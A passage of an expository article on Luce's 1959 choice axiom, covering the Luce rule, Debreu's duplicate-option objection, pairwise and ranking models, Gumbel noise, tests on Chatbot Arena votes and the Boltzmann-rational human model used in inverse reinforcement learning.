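# Luce's "Individual Choice Behavior" (1959): the choice axiom and its use as a model of human preferences in AI

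## The 1959 book, the choice axiom and the first objection to it

In *Individual Choice Behavior: A Theoretical Analysis* (Wiley, 1959), the American mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1925–2012) studied how the probability of choosing an option changes when other options are added to or removed from the menu, the set of options available on one occasion. Luce made one assumption, the choice axiom, and derived from it a formula in which each option has a positive strength and the probability of choosing it from a menu is proportional to that strength. Economists use the formula to estimate demand, and AI researchers use it as their standard model of the person whose preferences a machine has to learn.

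Luce came to psychology from mathematics. He wrote his doctorate at MIT on semigroups, a topic in abstract algebra, and before 1959 he worked mostly on social networks and decision theory. His 1959 book, which May (1960) reviewed for the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*, has 153 pages and proceeds by definitions, axioms, theorems and proofs. *Duncan Luce 1925-2012* (Batchelder, 2012) recounts that Luce then applied the choice axiom to psychophysics (the study of how sensation varies with the physical stimulus), signal detection, utility theory and learning theory.

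### Why choice became a matter of probability

In economic theory around 1950, the consumer had a fixed ranking of goods and always chose the best she could afford. Real people are less consistent. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) cite a 1997 experiment by Sippel in which 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when given the same menu a second time. Economists who assume a fixed ranking can say that such people made a mistake or that their tastes changed in between. The second explanation is always available, which makes the theory very hard to refute. Lenfant (2018), in *Probabilising the consumer*, quotes the psychologist George Katona making this complaint in 1953.

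Another approach is to count how often a person chooses each option. In 1936 the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen wrote p(x,y) for the probability that a consumer, facing the same two things several times, judges x the greater. He took the idea from psychologists' work on least perceptible differences. Someone who compares two nearly equal weights will call the first one heavier on some trials and lighter on others, and the frequencies indicate how far apart the weights seem. Economists mostly ignored the proposal until the 1950s, the decade of Luce's book, when experiments on preference and learning multiplied and several of them tried to build probability into the theory of the consumer.

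Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015) point out in *Average choice* that a choice probability can describe one person over many occasions or a crowd on one occasion. If 60 percent of a café's orders are for coffee, every customer may order it on some days and not others, or six in ten may order it every day. The formulas are the same in both cases, but their implications for any one customer are very different.

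### The axiom and the Luce rule

Write P(x;T) for the probability that a person picks x from the menu T. For a smaller menu S inside T, write P(S;T) for the probability that the pick from T falls somewhere in S, which is the sum of P(y;T) over the options y in S. The choice axiom is then

P(x;T) = P(x;S) · P(S;T), for every x in S and every S within T.

Suppose a café offers coffee, tea and milk, and a customer picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The customer therefore picks tea or milk with probability 0.4. If the coffee runs out and the customer then picks tea with probability 0.75, the axiom holds for tea, since 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. The axiom only requires the probabilities to multiply in this way, so it can hold even if the customer doesn't decide in two steps.

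Its main consequence takes a few lines. Let T be any menu that holds both x and y, and apply the axiom with S = {x,y}:

P(x;T) = P(x;{x,y}) · P({x,y};T)

P(y;T) = P(y;{x,y}) · P({x,y};T)

Divide the upper line by the lower one, assuming that P(y;T) is not zero. The common factor cancels:

P(x;T) / P(y;T) = P(x;{x,y}) / P(y;{x,y}).

The right-hand side does not contain T, so the odds between x and y do not depend on what else is on the menu. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The converse also holds. If the odds are constant, then P(y;T)/P(x;T) = P(y;S)/P(x;S) for every y in S, and summing over y in S gives P(S;T)/P(x;T) = 1/P(x;S), which is the axiom rearranged. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that the equivalence still holds when some probabilities are zero, as long as odds of the form 0/0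 are excluded.

To get from constant odds to strengths, suppose that each option in every pair has a nonzero chance of being chosen. Then each option on a larger menu T also has a nonzero chance. If P(x;T) were zero, the axiom applied to x and any other option y in T would give 0 = P(x;{x,y}) · P(y;T). Since P(x;{x,y}) is positive, P(y;T) would also be zero. Every option in T would then have probability zero, so the probabilities could not sum to one.

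Now pick any option r as a yardstick, set v(r) = 1, and give every other option the strength

v(x) = P(x;{x,r}) / P(r;{x,r}),

its odds against the yardstick. Take any menu T and add r to it if r is not there already. On the enlarged menu, by constant odds, the probability of x is v(x) times that of r, and the probability of y is v(y) times that of r. The odds of x over y are therefore v(x)/v(y), and by constant odds again they are the same on T itself. So the probabilities on T are proportional to the strengths, and because they sum to one,

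P(x;T) = v(x) / Σ v(y), with the sum over all y in T.

This is the Luce rule. The strengths are unique up to a common factor. If another set of strengths w gives the same probabilities, it gives the same odds, so w(x)/w(r) = v(x)/v(r), and w is v times the constant w(r)/v(r). Writing v(x) as the exponential of a score gives the form that economists call multinomial logit and computer scientists call softmax.

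For the café, strengths of 6, 3 and 1 reproduce the customer's choices, and so would 60, 30 and 10. The same three numbers fix the probabilities on every smaller menu:

| Menu | Coffee (6) | Tea (3) | Milk (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Coffee and tea | 0.67 | 0.33 | – |
| Coffee and milk | 0.86 | – | 0.14 |
| Tea and milk | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Tea has odds of 3 to 1 over milk whether or not there is coffee.

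### Options that nobody picks

Because strengths are positive, the Luce rule gives every option some chance, however bad it is. Records of purchases and trade flows are full of options that nobody picks. Luce saw the difficulty, and the 1959 axiom has two clauses, which Horan, in *Extended Luce Rules*, sets out. Where every pair within T leaves both options a chance, the product formula applies. Where some x in T never wins against some other option in T, one may strike x off the menu without changing anything else:

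P(R;T) = P(R∖{x}; T∖{x}), for any R within T.

Luce's examples include a gamble that has the same prize as another available gamble but a lower chance of winning it. He also warned that a zero in the data may only mean that the sample was small.

Some critics at the time found this treatment artificial. Horan shows that the axiom, together with two further conditions from the book, amounts to a procedure with a single scale of strengths: the person drops any option that lies too far below another on the menu, then applies the Luce rule to the rest. For example, a second café customer might never take milk when there is coffee, take milk over tea one time in four, and take tea over coffee one time in three. Under the 1959 wording, this customer never chooses milk from the full menu and chooses coffee twice as often as tea.

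In 1957 Luce had stated the axiom as the product formula alone, without a deletion clause, and he returned to that version in 1977. That version rules out this second customer. Milk is never chosen over coffee, so its probability on the full menu must be zero. But milk is chosen over tea a quarter of the time, so tea's probability on the full menu would also have to be zero, which contradicts tea being chosen over coffee a third of the time.

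Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' main theorem shows that a person's choices satisfy the bare formula if and only if she ranks all options consistently, considers only the highest-ranked ones on the menu, and breaks ties among them by the Luce rule. Someone who ranks coffee and tea equal and milk below them will choose coffee twice as often as tea from the full menu, and will never choose milk when either is available. The ordinary Luce rule is the case in which all options tie for the top.

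The theorem makes it less clear what a strength measures. On the usual reading, a strength of 6 against 3 means the customer likes coffee better than tea. In the theorem, the ranking determines which options are better, and the strengths determine only how often each of several equally good options is chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that the difference in strengths may come from habit or mental association. A table of choice probabilities with no zeros fits both readings equally well.

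### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu reviewed the book in the *American Economic Review* in 1960 and made an objection to the axiom that is still raised against it. In his example, described by Blavatskyy (2024) in *Debreu's choice model*, a listener chooses between a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor. Suppose the listener picks the Debussy over either Beethoven three times in five and does not care who conducts. The strengths are then 3, 2 and 2, so when all three are on offer, the Luce rule gives the Debussy a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43. The rule therefore predicts that adding a second conductor's version makes a listener who favoured Debussy more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy.

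If a person picks A and B equally often, adding an exact copy of B doesn't make A less attractive. A's probability should therefore stay near one half, with B and its copy taking a quarter each. The Luce rule instead gives each option a third, because all three have equal strength. On the café menu, adding a second pot of the same coffee would lower tea's probability from 0.30 to 3/16, about 0.19.

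Later writers turned the example into one about transport, the form most people now know. A commuter is evenly split between driving and taking the blue bus, and then the company adds a red bus on the same route. The Luce rule predicts that the probability of driving falls from one half to one third. But if the commuter behaves sensibly, it stays at one half and the probability of taking the blue bus drops to a quarter, so the odds of car over blue bus rise from 1 to 2, which violates IIA.

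Listing the two buses as a single option answers the objection for exact copies, but it works much less well for near-copies, such as a bus and a tram on the same street, or two recordings that a devoted listener can tell apart. Near-copies compete with the car too, though less than with each other, and the axiom contains no notion of similarity that could settle when to merge them. Later theories add one. In Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, from 1972, a copy takes its share from the option it copies and leaves the other options' shares unchanged. Blavatskyy weakens IIA so that copies behave as Debreu thought they should. His model keeps Luce's probabilities for pairs and differs only on menus of three or more.

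*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) applies the same test to Jev, a commercial AI model that returns a probability for each option in a list. The extra option was a paraphrase of a wrong answer. The right answer's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas the Luce rule predicts a fall to about 0.49. However, the paraphrase took about a third of the wrong answer's share, less than the half that a true copy would take.

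### The attraction effect

Debreu's objection rested on a thought experiment, but Tversky's experiments in the 1970s found that new options do take share mainly from the options they resemble. These results did not contradict a weaker property called regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. The Luce rule implies regularity because a new option only adds to the sum in the denominator. As late as 1977, Luce observed that no data had contradicted regularity.

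Five years later, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) supplied such data in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They studied the effect of adding an option that is worse than one existing option and has no advantage over it, but does have an advantage over the other. Suppose one beer is good and expensive, and another is ordinary and cheap. A third costs as much as the good one and is slightly less good. The third beer is still better in quality than the cheap one, but nobody has a reason to buy it, because the good one is better at the same price. The third beer is called a decoy, and the good beer is its target. According to The Decision Lab's *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice*, people chose between two options in each of six categories (cars, beers, restaurants, film, lotteries and television sets), and the researchers compared these choices with choices from three options, the third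 being a decoy.

Under the Luce rule, a decoy that takes 5 percent of the choices must shrink every other share by one twentieth, so a target at 50 percent drops to 47.5 percent. Huber and colleagues found that the target's share can rise. This is a worse failure than the one with the buses. A richer model with fixed values and random noise can handle near-copies if the noise on the two buses is correlated. But no model of that kind can produce the attraction effect, because an option that wins on a longer menu would also have won on the shorter one.

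The effect's importance outside the laboratory is less certain. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found it for beer, cars and television sets, and explained much of its variation with seven variables, including how well people knew the product and how similar the decoy looked to the target. But Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, report that it does not typically occur when people judge a drink by tasting it, or even when a photograph replaces one of the numbers, such as a hotel room's quality rating. They think numerical descriptions encourage the comparisons the effect depends on, and they doubt its practical importance. So although the attraction effect is good evidence that regularity can fail, it is rather weak evidence that this happens often in ordinary shopping.

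### Luce's defence

According to Batchelder, Luce offered the axiom as a deliberately simple theory with many consequences, not as the correct theory of choice. He did this so that when some behaviour violated one of those consequences, people could see which part of the theory needed elaboration. Later theorists added what he had left out, including the similarity of options and the effects of context. This is a fair defence of the axiom as a research tool, but it is less help to anyone who uses the Luce rule to infer a person's values from their choices, because that inference requires the rule to be roughly true of the person.

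In 1977 Luce defended the axiom on different grounds, writing that perhaps its greatest strength was "as a canon of probabilistic rationality". He regarded it as the natural probabilistic version of the principle, made famous by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that adding an inferior option should not change what a rational person chooses. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues offer a theorem as formal support. They prove that, under the axiom, the options a person sometimes picks are exactly those at the top of a consistent ranking, which is Arrow's kind of rationality, and that how often the person picks each one follows the ordinary rule for conditional probability.

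Debreu's commuter is still a problem for this defence. Suppose she prefers to drive on half of all days and to take a bus on the other half, and never cares about the colour of the bus. Each day she has a consistent ranking and acts on it. Over the year she drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time, and these frequencies break the axiom. Her choices do not seem irrational. She fails the theorem's rule for frequencies, which rationality in Arrow's sense does not require.

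It is also hard to test whether a given person satisfies the axiom. Ahn and colleagues report that Luce calculated in the book that a reliable direct test needs several thousand choices. He suggested looking for such samples in psychophysics, where a subject can judge the loudness of tones thousands of times. Samples this large are needed because odds are ratios, and an estimated ratio is unstable when its denominator is small. In 100 orders from the full café menu, about 30 teas and 10 milks would be expected, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of tea over milk would run from about 1.5 to 6. With 4,000 orders it would narrow to between 2.7 and 3.4, which is precise enough to detect whether the odds change when the coffee runs out. Few people will order thousands of drinks under constant conditions, and ordinary preference data contain far fewer choices per person.

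A test of the axiom depends on the menus as well as the sample size. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that the classical result assumes choices from every possible menu, which real data sets seldom contain. Data on pairs alone can refute the axiom, because constant odds imply the product rule. Under this rule, the odds of coffee over milk must equal the odds of coffee over tea times the odds of tea over milk, which for the café is 2 × 3 = 6. Data on pairs cannot establish the axiom, because a customer whose choices between pairs obey the product rule may still break the axiom on longer menus. This happens in Blavatskyy's model, where choices from pairs follow the Luce rule exactly but choices from menus of three do not.

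## From the axiom to models of pairs and rankings

On a menu of two, the Luce rule shortens to

P(x;{x,y}) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this formula in 1929, thirty years before Luce's book, as a way to rate chess players. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley–Terry model. Carroll and De Soete write in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior* that Bradley and Terry proposed it because it had useful statistical properties and seemed to describe people's choices well. Luce derived it from an assumption about choice that also extends it to menus of three or more options.

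### Scores and the product rule

Call the logarithm of an option's strength its score, s(x) = log v(x). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by v(x) gives

P(x;{x,y}) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference of scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The log-odds of x over y are s(x) − s(y). Coffee's score exceeds tea's by log 6 − log 3 = 0.69, which gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of coffee.

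Score differences add along a chain, so odds multiply, which gives the product rule. In the café, the odds of the customer choosing coffee over milk are 2 × 3 = 6, so we can calculate the probability of coffee as 0.86 from the other two pairs without observing that choice.

The saving grows quickly with the number of options. Bower (1960), in *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*, counts 57 possible menus for six options, and it takes 129 numbers to describe choices from all of them. If the Luce rule holds, five pairwise probabilities are enough to predict the other 124.

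### Rankings

Luce's ranking postulate treats a ranking as a series of choices. The customer picks the best drink from the full menu, strikes it off, picks the best of the remaining two, and so on. If each pick follows the Luce rule, the ranking coffee, tea, milk has probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45. For n options,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = the product, over i from 1 to n, of v(xᵢ) / (v(xᵢ) + … + v(xₙ)).

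The statistician Robin Plackett studied the same distribution in 1975, hence the name Plackett–Luce model.

Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020), in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, work in the opposite direction, from rankings to choices. They assume that knowing which options came first, and in what order, doesn't help predict the order of the rest. In the café, tea is above milk in three quarters of all rankings, and also in three quarters of those that begin with coffee. They prove that only Plackett–Luce distributions have this property. If the customer also picks from any short menu whichever drink on it is highest in her overall ranking, the choice axiom follows.

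The direction in which the customer builds the ranking turns out to matter. Suppose she names the worst drink first, then the worse of the remaining two. In a pair, naming tea as the worse drink amounts to naming coffee as the better one, so the probability of naming tea must be 2/3. The Luce rule gives that answer if each drink enters with the inverse of its strength: 1/6 for coffee, 1/3 for tea and 1 for milk. On the full menu these inverse strengths sum to 1.5, so she names milk as the worst with probability 1/1.5 = 0.667. She then names coffee as worse than tea with probability 1/3. The ranking tea, coffee, milk therefore has probability 0.222, whereas working from the top gives 0.3 × 6/7 = 0.257. The other rankings differ too:

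| Ranking, best drink first | Built from the best down | Built from the worst up |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, milk | 0.450 | 0.444 |
| Coffee, milk, tea | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| Tea, coffee, milk | 0.257 | 0.222 |
| Tea, milk, coffee | 0.043 | 0.083 |
| Milk, coffee, tea | 0.067 | 0.032 |
| Milk, tea, coffee | 0.033 | 0.028 |

Luce proved in the book that, for three or more options, ranking from best to worst and ranking from worst to best give the same probabilities only when all the options are equally strong. The result surprised people because the two procedures always agree for pairs. Anyone who fits the model to rankings therefore also assumes that people ranked the options from best to worst.

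### Thurstone's noise

In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a random utility model to explain choices that vary. Each option has a fixed value, random noise raises or lowers that value on each occasion, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Thurstone assumed that the noise was normally distributed. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that Thurstone made this assumption tentatively and suggested that others try different distributions.

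For pairs, normal noise and the Luce rule give almost the same predictions. Suppose the customer takes coffee over tea two times in three and tea over milk three times in four. With independent normal noise of equal spread, she should take coffee over milk 86.5 percent of the time. With the Luce rule, the figure is 85.7 percent. Bower reports that the predictions usually lie within a percentage point of each other, and that telling the two theories apart would require thousands of choices from each pair.

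Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed in the 1960s that noise with the double exponential distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, gives the Luce rule exactly. In this distribution, the probability of a value no greater than x is exp(−e^−x), and the right tail is longer than the left.

The proof is easiest to follow as a race. If Y is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution, then −log Y has the Gumbel distribution. Give each option the fixed value log v. Its total is then log v − log Y = log(v/Y), so the option with the highest total is the one with the smallest Y/v, and Y/v is a waiting time for something that arrives at rate v. Imagine that coffee arrives at rate 6, tea at rate 3 and milk at rate 1, and that the customer takes whichever comes first. The probability that coffee arrives first is

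∫ 6e^(−6t) · e^(−3t) · e^(−t) dt = 6/10, with t running from 0 to infinity.

Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once the coffee has arrived, the remaining waits for tea and milk are still exponential with rates 3 and 1. The whole order of arrival therefore follows the Plackett–Luce model. The economist Daniel McFadden used the same noise in 1974 to build the logit model that economists apply to travel and consumer demand.

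Bower derived the Luce rule differently, from a model of rats choosing at the fork of a maze. A rat looks down one alley, then either enters it or looks again. If it looks left or right at random, and enters each alley with a fixed probability when looking at it, its chance of ending up in one alley is that alley's entry probability divided by the sum of the two. Bower tested the model by counting how often the rats shifted their gaze between the alleys, and the counts closely matched its predictions. So using the Luce rule doesn't require assuming that choices come from noisy internal values.

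### Why the noise has to be Gumbel

Luce asked in 1959 which noise distributions would reproduce his axiom, and Yellott answered the question for noise that is independent and identically distributed across options. If the data come only from pairs, the Gumbel distribution works, but so do others. Pairwise choices depend only on the difference between two noise terms, and the axiom requires only that this difference have a logistic distribution. The formula for the known alternative takes about a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. Once the data include menus of three, only the Gumbel distribution works.

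Yellott also derived the Gumbel shape from a simpler idea. If a menu offers k identical portions each of coffee, tea and milk instead of one, it seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. The Luce rule has this property. With weights of 6, 3 and 1, for example, the probability of choosing coffee is 6k/(6k + 3k + k), which is always 0.6. Yellott proved that no other random utility model of this class has the property.

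The reason lies in what happens to the best of several noise terms. With k cups of coffee, the one that matters is the cup with the highest noise. The probabilities can only stay constant if the highest of k noise terms has the same distribution as a single term, shifted by some amount that is the same for every drink. Gumbel noise behaves this way, with a shift of log k:

[exp(−e^−x)]^k = exp(−e^−(x − log k)).

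If the noise has an upper bound, the largest noise term for each drink approaches that bound as k grows. The noise then makes no difference, and the customer always chooses coffee.

The same lopsided shape explains irreversibility. If the customer names the drink with the lowest total as worst, she is in effect picking the highest total after reversing every sign, and reversed Gumbel noise is not Gumbel. Her choices of the worst drink therefore break IIA. The odds of naming tea rather than coffee are 2 in the pair but 0.217/0.076, or about 2.8, on the full menu. Yellott points out that if we reverse the fixed values and leave the noise alone, choices of the best and the worst drink both satisfy the axiom. But the drink she names as worst may then differ from the one she would have ranked last when choosing from best to worst.

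All these results assume independent noise, and Debreu's objection applies to that assumption. Whatever makes a commuter feel like taking the bus this morning raises the appeal of both the red bus and the blue bus. If the two share their noise, adding the second bus does not make the commuter any more likely to prefer a bus to the car. Thurstone's model can allow correlated noise without other changes, and random utility in this broader sense has held up better than the Luce rule. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, cites an experiment with choices from every menu in a set, in which only 4 of 141 participants gave strong evidence against random utility.

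### Early tests of the product rule

The product rule did well in its first tests. In one experiment that Bower describes, rats chose sugar over wheat 55 percent of the time and wheat over casein, a milk protein, 70 percent of the time. The rule predicts 74 percent for sugar over casein, and the rats chose sugar 73.8 percent of the time. College students choosing between two-colour paint schemes for cars came within two percentage points of the prediction in both of the studies he lists. One of these studies also offered 170 students menus of three and four schemes. The average odds between two schemes were 2.15 on pairs, 2.21 on menus of three and 2.19 on the menu of four, although opposite changes in the individual odds could cancel out in these averages.

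The product rule can fail when some options are nearly identical. Carroll and De Soete give the example of someone who cannot decide between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Acapulco. If a dollar is added to the Hawaii package, she will choose it over plain Hawaii almost every time, say 99 times in 100. By the product rule, its odds against Acapulco are then 99 × 1, so she must also choose it over Acapulco 99 times in 100. Yet a dollar would hardly affect a choice between two different places. Shared noise explains the difference. Her mood about Hawaii is the same for both Hawaii packages and cancels out when she compares them, so a tiny advantage decides the choice.

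David Rumelhart and James Greeno tested the idea in 1971 with nine celebrities: three politicians, three film actresses and three male athletes. They asked 234 undergraduates which person in each of the 36 pairs they would rather talk with for fifteen minutes. Under the product rule, if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Rumelhart and Greeno concluded that their data violated this condition. Carroll and De Soete later found that Thurstone's model, with one value per celebrity, fitted the same choices poorly. A model that placed the celebrities on a two-dimensional map fitted better. On that map, the politicians, actresses and athletes fell into separate regions.

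The experiment cannot show that any single student broke the rule, because each student judged each pair only once and the analysis pooled all the students' judgments. Even if every student obeyed the product rule, the pooled percentages could violate it if the options had different strengths for different students.

### 1.8 million votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by score. Language models come in families of near-copies, such as dated releases of one model or a large and a small model of the same generation, so the site offers a natural test, larger than any laboratory could run. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million votes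 cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024.

They let the log-odds between two models equal their score difference times a multiplier k. For unrelated models they set k to 1. A value above 1 means that votes between relatives are more lopsided than the scores imply. Before looking at any votes, they sorted related pairs into three groups by public information about the models. For the main estimate they dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 50 remaining votes:

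| Relation between the two models | Pairs | Multiplier | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same lab, different generation | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

The departure is larger when the two models are more closely related. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their 7,797 decisive votes, while the two models' results against the same other models implied 60.3 percent. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 55 percent to 57 and a predicted 70 percent to 76.

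In Thurstone's model, two options whose noise has correlation ρ should have a multiplier of about 1/√(1 − ρ), if unrelated options have independent noise. A multiplier of 1.37 would then correspond to a noise correlation of 0.47 between versions of one model.

Bakshi and colleagues tested other explanations for the effect. Giving every model a separate score for each week left the version multiplier at 1.36, so drift over time does not explain the effect. Unrelated models that entered the site within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The treatment of ties matters more. Visitors declared a tie in 44 percent of votes between versions, compared with 35 percent between unrelated models, and including every tie in the statistical model lowers the version multiplier to 1.21. In a smaller set of votes on 53 newer models from 2025, the multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Jointly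 these differ from 1, but the evidence for each group alone is weak.

Similar wording predicted lopsided votes better than similar meaning did. Once the analysis included how similarly two models' answers were worded, knowing that the models were related added almost nothing to the prediction in the 2025 data, but it still added something in the 2024 data. The votes do not show why pairs of related models differ from other pairs. Visitors may compare similar answers on the few details that differ, or different visitors may favour different families of models. Either would produce the pattern.

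The failure hardly affects the leaderboard. About 89 percent of the votes are between unrelated models, and correcting for family ties moved no model by more than 8 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A difference of 8 points shifts an even match by about one percentage point. No two siblings swapped places. The error matters to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, because scores understate the better sibling's advantage. The lab can avoid the problem by using direct votes between the two versions. In simulations, about 260 such votes gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

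### Adding a near-copy to the menu

Visitors to Chatbot Arena see only two answers at a time, so their votes can test the product rule but not IIA. To vary the menu, Bakshi and colleagues had eight inexpensive language models answer 200 prompts from the site and asked four other language models to pick the best answer from menus of two or three. This gave 138,400 judgments.

The key comparison was between two menus of three answers, one with answers from two sibling models and an outsider, and the other with the second sibling replaced by an unrelated model of about equal strength. Under the Luce rule, the odds of choosing the outsider's answer over the first sibling's are the same on both menus. If the second sibling's votes would otherwise go mainly to the first, those odds are higher on the menu with both siblings.

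When the researchers pooled the choices over all prompts, the log-odds were higher by 0.10 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.16), and all four judges shifted in this direction. The effect is real but small compared with the shift of 0.69, a doubling of the odds, that would result if an exact copy took votes only from its twin.

Part of even this small shift may come from pooling votes across prompts. Suppose two siblings both excel at coding and write poor verse. The second sibling then takes most of its votes on coding prompts, where the first had many and the outsider few. The pooled odds therefore move towards the outsider even if the judge obeys the Luce rule on every prompt. Siblings did tend to do well on the same prompts. The correlation between their win rates was 0.35 for versions and 0.27 for sizes, against 0.09 for unrelated models. When the researchers compared odds within each prompt,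 the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear shift of 0.12 each, and the other two did not.

These judges are language models, and the evidence from people is weaker. Bakshi and colleagues also examined PRISM, a data set in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers shown on one screen. People gave related models more similar ratings than unrelated ones, as would be expected if the ratings of related models shared noise. But only one related pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, clearly took votes from each other as the similar options do in Debreu's example.

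## The Boltzmann-rational human in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward she is pursuing. The reward assigns a number to each outcome, and a machine can then try to maximise this reward on her behalf.

Behaviour alone does not determine the reward. A chess player who gives up her queen may be trying to lose, or she may be trying to win and have missed a threat. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out the hypothesis that people act against their own preferences, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024).

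Researchers therefore have to assume how reward produces behaviour before they can infer reward from behaviour. The simplest assumption is that people always do what is best for them. Under this assumption, a customer who orders coffee most days and tea on a few must value the two exactly equally. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this assumption, called perfect optimality, as one of three standard ones. The other two allow for mistakes, and in both, the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward.

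### From strength to reward

AI researchers add one step to the Luce rule. They set each option's strength to

v(x) = exp(β × r(x)),

where r(x) is the reward of x and β, the rationality parameter, is zero or more. The probability of choosing x from menu T is then

P(x;T) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(y)), with the sum over all y in T.

A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution with the same form in statistical physics.

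The choice axiom guarantees that strengths exist but does not relate them to reward, so it does not imply the exponential, which *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) presents as a further assumption. If all rewards are positive, setting v(x) = r(x) also satisfies the axiom, but it predicts different choices. With the exponential, the odds depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same odds as rewards of 102 and 101. With v(x) = r(x), the odds are 2 in the first case and about 1.01 in the second.

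In the café, rewards of 1.79 for coffee, 1.10 for tea and 0 for milk reproduce the customer's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when β is 1. If β rises to 2, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At β = 0 she picks each drink a third of the time, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she picks coffee approaches 1.

Since β appears only in the product β × r(x), doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. No amount of data on her choices can distinguish a careful customer with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. This matters a great deal if a robot serves two people and has to decide whose preference is stronger, but not if it only needs to know her favourite drink.

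### Learning a reward from choices

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses Bayes' rule to learn the unknown reward. The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible reward, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose a robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either its owner gets a reward of 1 from coffee and 0 from tea, or the reverse. With β = 1, a coffee lover picks coffee with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73, and a tea lover picks it with probability 0.27. After the owner picks coffee once, the probability that she is a coffee lover is

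(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

A second coffee raises it to 0.88, and a tea after that brings it back to 0.73. With β = 3, a single coffee would have raised it to 0.95, as much as three coffees do with β = 1. Here the hypotheses fix the scale of the rewards, so β determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence. A robot that assumes too high a β will become confident faster than the evidence justifies.

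When there are many possible rewards, the exact calculation is often infeasible. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that researchers then approximate it or look for the single reward that makes the observed choices most probable.

### Single actions and whole routes

Some tasks, such as walking across a room, take many choices rather than one. One way to extend the model to these tasks is to apply the Luce rule to each action separately. The strength of an action a in situation s is then exp(β Q\*(s,a)), where Q\*(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes that action now and acts optimally afterward. Skalse and Abate call this version "Boltzmann rationality".

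*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead used a single probability distribution over complete sequences of decisions, or trajectories. Each trajectory has a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

The two versions differ when some first steps leave more routes open than others. Suppose a walker can go left along a single path, or go right to a second junction where the path divides in two. All three routes are equally good. If she chooses action by action, she goes left half the time and takes each right-hand route a quarter of the time. If she chooses among whole routes, each has probability one third, so she goes right two times in three. Choosing one junction at a time gives the same result only if the second junction counts as worth log 2 more than either path leading from it (with β = 1), as if having a choice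 were valuable in itself. The two versions agree when each first step leaves only one route, and they converge as β grows if one route is clearly the best.

When chance affects the outcome, the version with whole routes can treat the walker as if she chose the chance events as well as her own actions. The third standard model, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by assuming that she maximises her expected reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random at each step.

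### Why the errors might be exponential

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula without Luce's axiom. They assume that a person's average reward falls short of the best available reward by a fixed amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average, and they select the one whose probabilities are most spread out (the one with maximum entropy) because it adds no further assumptions about the person's choices.

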